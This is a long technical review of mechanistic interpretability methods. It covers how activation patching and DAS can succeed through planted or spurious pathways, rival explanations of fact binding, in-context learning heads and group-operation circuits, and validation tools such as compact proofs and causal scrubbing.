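Researchers usually cannot tell whether a successful patch used the wrong route, because they don't know the right one. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. After a successful patch, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the success had depended on them.

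DAS readily used the planted pathways. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task came mainly through the pathways.

Measuring the distance between patched activations and ordinary ones, as Grant and colleagues had done, did not reliably identify patches that succeeded through the wrong route. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than other successful patches did.

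Liu and Chen had more success by examining later layers. They kept each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. A large loss suggests that the patch relied on abnormal activity. When a pathway pushed neurons outside their ranges, the test scored patches that worked through the wrong route higher than patches that worked through the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of comparisons, where chance is 50 per cent. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the figure fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models.

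In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful patches on a verb-agreement task did so, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions that seemed to carry the information normally. These results suggest that patches rarely succeed through this kind of wrong route in ordinary use, but they do not measure how often patches succeed through the kind that is harder to detect.

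### What an unrestricted map can do

Measuring an activation along a direction is one way to redescribe it. More generally, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the activation into a new set of numbers. They swap the numbers that match a variable in the algorithm, then reverse the map to get an activation the network can use. Standard DAS allows only rotations, which turn the axes without stretching them.

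Even with rotations, rival algorithms can pass the same test. Suppose the adding network holds x, y and z as three separate numbers at L1 and adds them in a single step. Swapping the intermediate sum from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should give 9 + 3 = 12 if the network first computes x + y, and 1 + 12 = 13 if it first computes y + z.

Both predictions come true if we can choose a different direction for each explanation. Patching along the direction for x + y gives (4, 5, 3), so the output is 12. Patching along the direction for y + z gives (1, 5.5, 6.5), so the output is 13. Both predictions hold for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

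Nonlinear maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
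- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that insert values arising from real inputs. Because different inputs have different activations, the map can depend on which inputs a swap involves. Because every output is reachable, the map can also return an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs some of the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

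The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the task about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they achieved 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights. They could also align the algorithm to the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even after training.

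A perfect score from such a map provides almost no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. If the map would almost certainly get that score whether or not the network uses the algorithm, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Limited training data makes a perfect match harder to achieve. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input therefore helps detect a map that has only memorised the right responses. On a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map they tried, probably because even their nonlinear map was not flexible enough.

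### Are linear maps restrictive enough?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and skew the axes but cannot bend them. This has some empirical support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, and a search limited to linear maps would miss any such representation in a language model.

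Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly changed the preferred verb form.

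The map linked a direction that distinguishes the subject's gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the first direction separates the two groups of inputs cleanly enough and the second can switch the output. Unlike a dormant direction, the second may be active on ordinary inputs. If it is, the patched activation can resemble one the network normally produces on other inputs, which makes the false route harder to detect.

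A rotation can produce the same effect, but only under stricter conditions. In the example with two numbers, patching along the diagonal raises the second number by 1, the most any direction can. If the output changed only when the second number exceeded 3, no rotation could change it, but a linear map that stretched the activation could. In the experiments, rotations had some effect on the verb but were much less successful than a map that could also stretch and skew two dimensions.

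Even when the proposed algorithm is plausible, a successful patch may not show that the model uses it. Llama 3.1 8B might add two-digit numbers by recording whether to carry a one. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that appeared to control this variable, since swapping its value changed the tens digit. But ablating the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Self-repair might have hidden a larger loss, so the small drop does not by itself prove that the model adds without them.

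They therefore moved activations within those two dimensions and recorded the answers. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along the other changed the answer. Neither group lay in a region that changed the tens digit. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

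### Can the restriction be tested?

An interchange experiment can show that at least one permitted map makes the network agree with the algorithm on the tested swaps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Agreement supports a claim about the network's normal computation only if the permitted maps could not easily have produced it in a network that doesn't use the algorithm. Lin and Liu list a similar assumption for this kind of research, that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical artefacts.

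Researchers can test whether a class of maps is too permissive by running the same search where it should fail, such as on a network with random weights or with an absurd algorithm like the rule about gender and verbs. If the search scores just as well in these cases, its success on the real question is weak evidence for the proposed algorithm.

Passing these tests does not prove the restriction is right. A class of maps that fails on random networks may still find false variables in trained ones, which have more meaningful directions to combine, or it may exclude the variable the network uses. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while a sufficiently complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues saw this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations,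 but could not justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The best support for a restriction therefore comes from evidence from outside the search. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues could point to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers in separate experiments.

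## What happened when rival explanations were tested by intervention

In three published disputes, researchers used interventions to compare rival explanations directly. The first was about how language models look up facts stated in a prompt, and the models turned out to use all three of the proposed methods. The second was about how language models pick up a task from examples, and which explanation did better depended on how researchers measured learning. The third was about how small networks combine permutations, and the two explanations each described part of the same mechanism.

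### Three ways to look up a fact

Consider a prompt that lists what four people love (ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim) and then asks what Tim loves. To answer "tea", a model has to connect, or *bind*, each person to the right item and then retrieve the item it needs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three explanations of the retrieval step:

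- **Positional:** the model works out that the question is about the fourth pair and retrieves the item in the fourth pair. This was the prevailing view.
- **Lexical:** the model carries the name "Tim" forward and retrieves the item that goes with it.
- **Reflexive:** an earlier step has already located the item and passes on a pointer, which later layers follow to the word "tea".

Tokens in these models can receive information only from earlier tokens. The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?" because the token "Tim" would have to contain information about "tea", which comes after it. A pointer would give the model another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim".

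All three explanations predict "tea" without an intervention, and a poorly chosen patch wouldn't distinguish them either. Suppose the source prompt had the same list but asked "What does Ann love?" The patch would carry over "first pair", "Ann" or a pointer to "ale", depending on the mechanism, but all three explanations would predict the answer "ale".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore rearranged the list as well. In their source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at this prompt's last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the original prompt.

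| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Patch has no effect | Nothing | tea |

"Pie" is also the right answer to the source prompt, so the patch might have carried over a finished answer instead of a pointer. A further test used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. A finished answer would make the model say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not say "cod" when it was patched at the usual layer, but it did when it was patched one layer later. The later patch was a necessary control because, without it, the result at the usual layer could have meant that the model suppresses any word missing from its prompt.

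### All three at once

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and used lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism predicted nearly all of the answers when the source question was about the first or last group, but only about 20 per cent when it was about a group in the middle.

In the middle, the lexical mechanism mostly took over when the question asked for the last member of the group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. Many other answers fitted none of the three predictions, but these tended to come from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism picked out, so the model may have located the group only roughly.

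This helps explain why earlier researchers favoured the positional mechanism. Some had tested lists of only two or three groups, where nearly every group is the first or the last. Others had used lists of seven groups and found that the positional explanation predicted the model's behaviour poorly. A patch that perfectly separates the rival explanations on a short list can still mislead researchers about what happens on a long one.

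Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that gives each item a score by adding three terms. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one item. The positional term is a bell curve, narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. They fitted the formula to the results of patches covering all 8,000 combinations of the three predicted positions, and tested it on combinations they had held back. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the model's probabilities, the averages for one task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model were:

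| Explanation | Match |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every item equally probable | 0.50 |
| Positional only, with an exact position | 0.44 |

The prevailing view, in the last row, did worse than treating every item as equally probable. Most of this failure came from assuming that the model's position information is exact. When position was treated as approximate, the positional mechanism alone did better than the other two mechanisms together.

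The patch therefore refuted the claim that these models always retrieve by position. It could not establish which explanation should replace that claim, because the three mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. Baetu raised the same objection to the DNA experiment. A single run outputs one word, but several mechanisms may have raised that word's score, and others may have raised the scores of words that scored slightly lower. A run on the first group and a run on a middle group could each be crucial in the weak sense and still favour different mechanisms.

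### Other networks and another candidate

The balance between mechanisms also differs between networks. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used the same kind of patch on 22 models and 29 tasks. Thirteen models applied RoPE, a standard way of encoding token positions, identically in every layer. The other nine were hybrids that varied the encoding between layers or left it out of some. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in every uniform RoPE model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 65 per cent in a Qwen2.5 model to 22 per cent in a Gemma 4 model.

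These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in the RoPE model, 0.40 in a model where half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 0.14 in a model where the remaining layers also had no position encoding. This is good evidence that the encoding itself changes which mechanism a network learns. Earlier studies had looked only at RoPE models, so they could not have found this even with flawless patching.

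Even the small RoPE model gave mostly lexical answers when asked which box contains an object, the task used in this comparison. Depending on the model, 17 to 32 per cent of answers fitted none of the three mechanisms. Some of these may be near misses by the positional mechanism, but a mechanism that nobody has listed could also have produced some of them.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces how the list had already grown, from abstract "binding IDs" to tags based on order, and then to lexical and reflexive tags. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) have since proposed a grid, in which the model indexes each fact by two numbers, one for the person and one for the type of fact. They studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current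 home. "Tim loves tea" contains only one type of fact, so the grid and a simple position predict the same answer.

Dai and his co-authors found a plane in the model's activations where the facts were arranged roughly in a grid. When they moved the activation for a fact around this plane, its logit was highest in the fact's own cell. Shifting the type of fact by one step raised the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell, while changing the activations in random directions had little effect. They found the plane by predicting the two numbers from the activations, not by searching for patches that changed the output, so the plane is less likely than a direction found by DAS to be an artefact of the search.

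The grid is best seen as a more detailed version of the positional mechanism, and it could operate alongside the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The patch with four different answers could not have detected the grid. Duhem argued that eliminating some explanations does not establish the ones that remain, because there may be rivals no one has listed.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

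Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt (*in-context learning*). Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model may answer "late". Two kinds of attention head might be responsible. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *Function-vector heads*, or FV heads, write a summary of the task into the residual stream. Adding the summary for this task to the residual stream can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples.

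Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The *induction score* is the share of attention that a head pays to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, measured on random sequences that repeat.
- The *FV score* comes from activation patching. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear, restored the head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the right answer.

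Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads or FV heads drive in-context learning by ablating the heads with the highest induction scores and, separately, those with the highest FV scores. Ablating the type that drives in-context learning should do more damage. They used mean ablation on between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the FV scores, with ten examples in each prompt.

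Ablating FV heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. But ablating induction heads also lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, and the gap between FV and induction heads narrowed as the number of ablated heads grew. On these results alone, both explanations could be partly right.

Overlap between induction heads and FV heads complicated the comparison. Few heads were in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in seven models there were none. But the top FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Ablating more induction heads therefore meant ablating more heads that also worked as FV heads.

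Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap by sparing the top 2 per cent of FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads then did about as much damage as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the earlier effect of ablating induction heads had apparently come from heads that were also FV heads.

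The control treats both kinds of head alike, which makes the difference convincing. But the small effect of ablating induction heads shows only that the models don't need them while the top FV heads are intact, and self-repair may have hidden some of the induction heads' contribution. Induction heads were also chosen by where they attend, while FV heads were chosen by how much they help the model answer correctly on tasks similar to the test tasks, so it is less surprising that ablating FV heads lowers accuracy. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces the FV heads' advantage but doesn't remove it.

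### A different measure reverses the result

Earlier support for induction heads came largely from work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in 2022, who measured in-context learning differently. They compared how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. *Loss* is a measure of prediction error, and a model that makes good use of context should have a lower loss later in the text:

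token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference, the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating FV heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Both camps had been right about what they measured, but they had used the same name for two different abilities.

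*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms the reversal and contains a clue to its cause. The damage from ablating FV heads soon levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing later in the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.5 at token 500, a difference of 0.5. If ablating FV heads adds 0.2 to both, the difference is still 0.5. If ablating induction heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, the difference falls to 0.3. Because the measure is this difference, it can miss a large amount of damage that is equal at both points.

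The same experiments included models that gained layers during training and models that reused layers in a loop. Both relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did. In all three kinds of model, though, FV heads still mattered more than induction heads for accuracy on tasks with examples.

Model size also affected the results. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. Some of the studies that favoured induction heads had used very small models, because these are easier to analyse in detail. The ablations clearly show which heads large models need most for tasks with examples, but this finding should not be extended to small models or to the other measure.

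### Can one kind of head turn into the other?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change from FV to induction.

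Yin and Steinhardt suggest two interpretations. The first is that heads learn induction early because it is simple, then replace it with something that works better. This fits the order of events, but some FV heads never had a high induction score. The second is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention between the two. In that case, FV heads without much induction should matter less, yet ablating them still did considerable damage. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first interpretation and propose ablating induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

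Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared during training, long before strong function vector (FV) heads did. Ablating heads in a fully trained model does not show which heads were responsible at that earlier stage.

Other research suggests that the two explanations overlap. A head can perform induction on something more abstract than a particular word, such as the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, whatever the items are. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) notes that some researchers call FV heads "symbolic induction heads" for this reason, and identifies other heads that copy whole concepts spread over several tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a hybrid in models given sums whose answers are all one too high. The heads are arranged like an induction circuit, but they write "add one" instead of copying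 a token.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests the connection by intervention. The researchers extracted a function vector for the ABA rule from a Gemma 2 model and added it to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. Random vectors of the same size didn't help. They then added the vector again while ablating other heads:

| Heads ablated after adding the vector | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
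|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% |
| Symbolic induction heads | 65% | 89% |
| Heads that retrieve the item to output | 13% | 29% |

The function vector fully replaced the output of the symbolic induction heads on ABB, where the third item repeats the second, but only partly replaced it on ABA. We would expect this if a function vector is largely the product of abstract induction. If it is, asking which of the two drives in-context learning is a bad question. Some of the damage in the last row may come from the use of zero ablation.

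*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some FV heads selected for their sensitivity to the examples promote the right answer, while others oppose it. Ablating a mixed group shows only the net effect, so it may understate what the helpful heads contribute. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are therefore much weaker evidence of what the heads compute than of which heads matter more.

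### Two explanations of how a network combines shuffles

The third dispute is about networks so small that researchers can test them on every possible input. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, called permutations, and applying two in succession always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result of combining them, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this, which can be combined and undone, a *group*.

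Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies groups using matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices matches doing one permutation after the other. On this account, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two permutations.
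2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the right answer.
3. For each of the 120 candidates, it multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes the candidate, and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is highest for the right answer, because undoing it leaves every object where it started.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but argued that it sorts permutations into sets called *cosets*. For example, the permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form one coset, and those that move it to place 4 form another. They argued that the network multiplies matrices only in a trivial case, which tracks whether a permutation is odd or even.

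A simplified example shows how a neuron could use them. Suppose the neuron has to detect whether the object that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. The first permutation moves that object to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 5. The object from place 1 therefore ends in place 5 exactly when k equals j. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first permutation when k is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. From the second, it receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for the same values of j. The two inputs sum to zero exactly when k equals j.

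The neuron's ReLU activation function turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron also does not respond when the sum is negative. A second neuron with all the signs reversed responds in those cases. Together, they respond whenever the object does *not* end in place 5. Similar neurons for the other 24 combinations of start and finish provide enough information to identify the right permutation.

### Evidence that fitted both

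Both sides had causal evidence. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, ablating the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the main matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.79 from guessing among the 120 answers. Ablating the parts that their explanation treats as irrelevant did no harm. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the same task and removed the neurons whose activity did not follow cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the networks.

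Stander and colleagues argued that most of their opponents' evidence was also consistent with cosets, and simple arithmetic shows why. For the representation these networks learn most often, the diagonal total in step 3 equals the number of objects that return to their original place, minus one. An object returns exactly when the candidate and the right answer move it to the same place. So the total also equals the number of cosets from the example above that the two permutations share, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and a candidate that moves two objects to the same places as the right answer scores 2 − 1 = 1. Both explanations therefore rank the candidates in the same order, although they describe different steps inside the network.

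Stander and colleagues therefore designed interventions to test specific features of their circuit. They swapped the vectors that represent the two inputs, reversed signs, added noise, and replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps a negative number's size but drops its sign. The coset account implies that the last change should lower the loss, because each neuron would then respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. The loss fell to almost zero, and they pointed out that the matrix account doesn't predict this. But the matrix account doesn't predict the opposite either, so this was not yet a test on which the two accounts disagreed.

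Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions in a case where the coset account could not be true. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.) They trained networks to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group doesn't divide into smaller cosets that a network could use.

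| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the vectors for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

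Every intervention changed accuracy in the same direction for both groups, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value again reduced the loss. The coset account had passed tests that it would probably have passed even if it were false, so they were not severe tests in Mayo's sense. A different mechanism can explain the effect of the absolute value. ReLU of a number equals half the number plus half its absolute value. If the first terms cancel when the network sums its neurons, using the absolute value doubles the signal and makes an already accurate network more confident.

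### The explanation that neither side had listed

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The main representation uses four-by-four matrices, each of which rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, much as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. The networks had learned these five vectors, and a neuron's response to an input depends on where the input's matrix moves one of them.

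This explains what both sides had seen. The matrices determine the response, so the weights look as if they came from a representation. There are only five places for the vector to go, so the response takes only five values, one for each coset. Wu and his co-authors prove that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it has this form. For a pair of inputs x and y, the network scores each candidate z roughly as follows:

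score(z) = − sum over all pairs of vectors b, b′ of (b · Mb′) × ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

Here a is a fixed vector, and M is the matrix for undoing x, doing z and undoing y, ordered so that M changes nothing when z is right. If b and b′ are the same vector, the ReLU term is zero and the pair drops out. When z is right, b · Mb′ is therefore −1/4 for every remaining pair, for vectors of length 1, and the minus sign in front makes the score positive. When z is wrong, M moves some b′ onto a different vector b, so b · Mb′ is 1 for that pair, which lowers the score.

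The new account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and his co-authors, who had found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs only five vectors, which form 25 pairs and so require at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

The matrix and coset accounts were compatible as descriptions of individual neurons. They conflicted only as descriptions of the complete algorithm, and both were wrong about that, so no experiment could have given the correct answer by favoring one over the other.

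### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues supported their own account with *compact proofs* rather than interventions. The method was introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee how often it is right without trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof.

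A computer program receives the network's weights and the explanation, then works out a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can shift the comparison.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On these, the real network must also be right.

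If the right answer leads by 8 logits in the idealised network, and that lead can differ by at most 5 in the real network, the real network also gives the right answer. If the limit is 9, the program can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. A false explanation can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful, but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

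The explanation must also save time, because trying every input would give the exact accuracy without any understanding. Under the five-vector account, the idealised network has the same margin for every input, so the program can find that margin with a single run.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100 per cent. The program based on the five-vector account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4 per cent on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. The matrix account lacked a description of how the neurons carry out the multiplication, so it could not yield a useful guarantee either.

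Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their explanation, because either the vector a differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. The same task and training method therefore produced some networks that fit the explanation and others that nobody fully understands.

A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, because the program has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves unspecified. All the networks showed the coset pattern, but the coset explanation leaves much about the weights unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a program involves judgment, and that they may have made the coset version more pessimistic than necessary.

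They regard proofs and interventions as complementary. An intervention whose result contradicts an explanation can be strong evidence against it, but a result that fits may be only weak evidence for it. A compact proof can be strong evidence for an explanation when it succeeds, but its failure may be only weak evidence against one. A patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. A proof can't, because it succeeds only if the idealised network's weights are close to the real ones. Even a tight guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since another explanation might give an equally tight one.

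The method is still far from settling disputes about language models. Its inventors developed it on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that small, patternless differences between a model and its explanation were a major obstacle. The proof must allow for the worst case of each difference, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

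## Can several tests settle what one cannot?

A circuit explanation makes more than one prediction, so researchers can test it in more than one way. If one test contradicts the explanation, someone who wants to keep it needs to find one faulty assumption behind that test. If several tests contradict it, they may need to find several faulty assumptions, unless all the tests depended on the same one.

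### Testing a whole explanation at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to combine many patches into one test. If an explanation is right, researchers can swap some activations without affecting the behaviour. They make all these swaps together and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D combines them to check whether at least one is. The third number and another component, C, are supposed to play no part. The test then works backwards from the output:

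1. Researchers draw the hypothesis as a graph and match each step to a component.
2. They pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7). D's answer should be "yes", so they may replace D's activation with one from any other input where the answer is "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. To compute D's activation for (8, 0, 4), they need A and B. They take A from another input whose first number is above 3, and B from another input whose second number is not.
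4. Wherever the hypothesis implies that something doesn't matter, they use a random input. C's activation comes from one, and so do the second and third numbers that A receives.
5. They repeat this for many starting inputs and average the loss.

The result is a single score for the whole explanation:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after the swaps) / (loss with shuffled answers − original loss)

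Redwood Research tested several versions of an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The first claim was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks the nesting. Two further claims specified where these heads get their information. With one or the other added, the explanation recovered 88 or 84 per cent of the model's performance, and with both it recovered 72 per cent. More specific explanations permit more swaps between inputs, so they have more chances to fail. In the most specific version, a single run could combine 51 inputs.

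The researchers also tested the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35 per cent. The score rose to 86 per cent after they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some other routes for information.

It is hard to say whether a score of 72 or 86 per cent is good. One of the developers later admitted confusion about what the scores meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. The group stopped working on interpretability partly because of low scores.

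### When gains and losses cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial computations whose workings were known. The method did well on one that added four digits in a particular order. Hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had a higher loss, and harmless changes, such as swapping the first two digits, did not change the loss.

But the method also gave a perfect score to some false hypotheses. In one example, a network should add up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. If so, researchers can replace that number with the last number of any other list. Suppose the other numbers add up to 10:

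| Last number | Number inserted | Right answer | Network's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is 2, the same as before the swaps. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100 per cent of the performance, even though the swaps changed the network's answer in half the cases.

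This kind of mistake is more likely when the network performs imperfectly, because the swaps can then improve some answers. Looking at the error on each input would expose it. So would measuring the average *squared* error, which rises from 4 to 6, or comparing the network's answers with its answers before the swaps instead of with the correct answers.

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It also cannot show which algorithm a component uses if the hypothesis describes only the result, such as "this part sorts a list". So although making many swaps at once tests an explanation more thoroughly, it still can't decide between rivals that predict the same thing.

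### Three criteria and six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses separate statistical tests rather than one combined score. The tests are based on three properties that an ideal circuit should have: it preserves the network's behaviour, the behaviour is located entirely within it, and it contains nothing unnecessary. Each test has a null hypothesis, which researchers reject only if the data count strongly against it.

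- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to score higher on a random input. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's chance to be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the scores of the full network.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a useless one. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were useless, and removed connections from those. A circuit connection had to matter more than 90 per cent of these.

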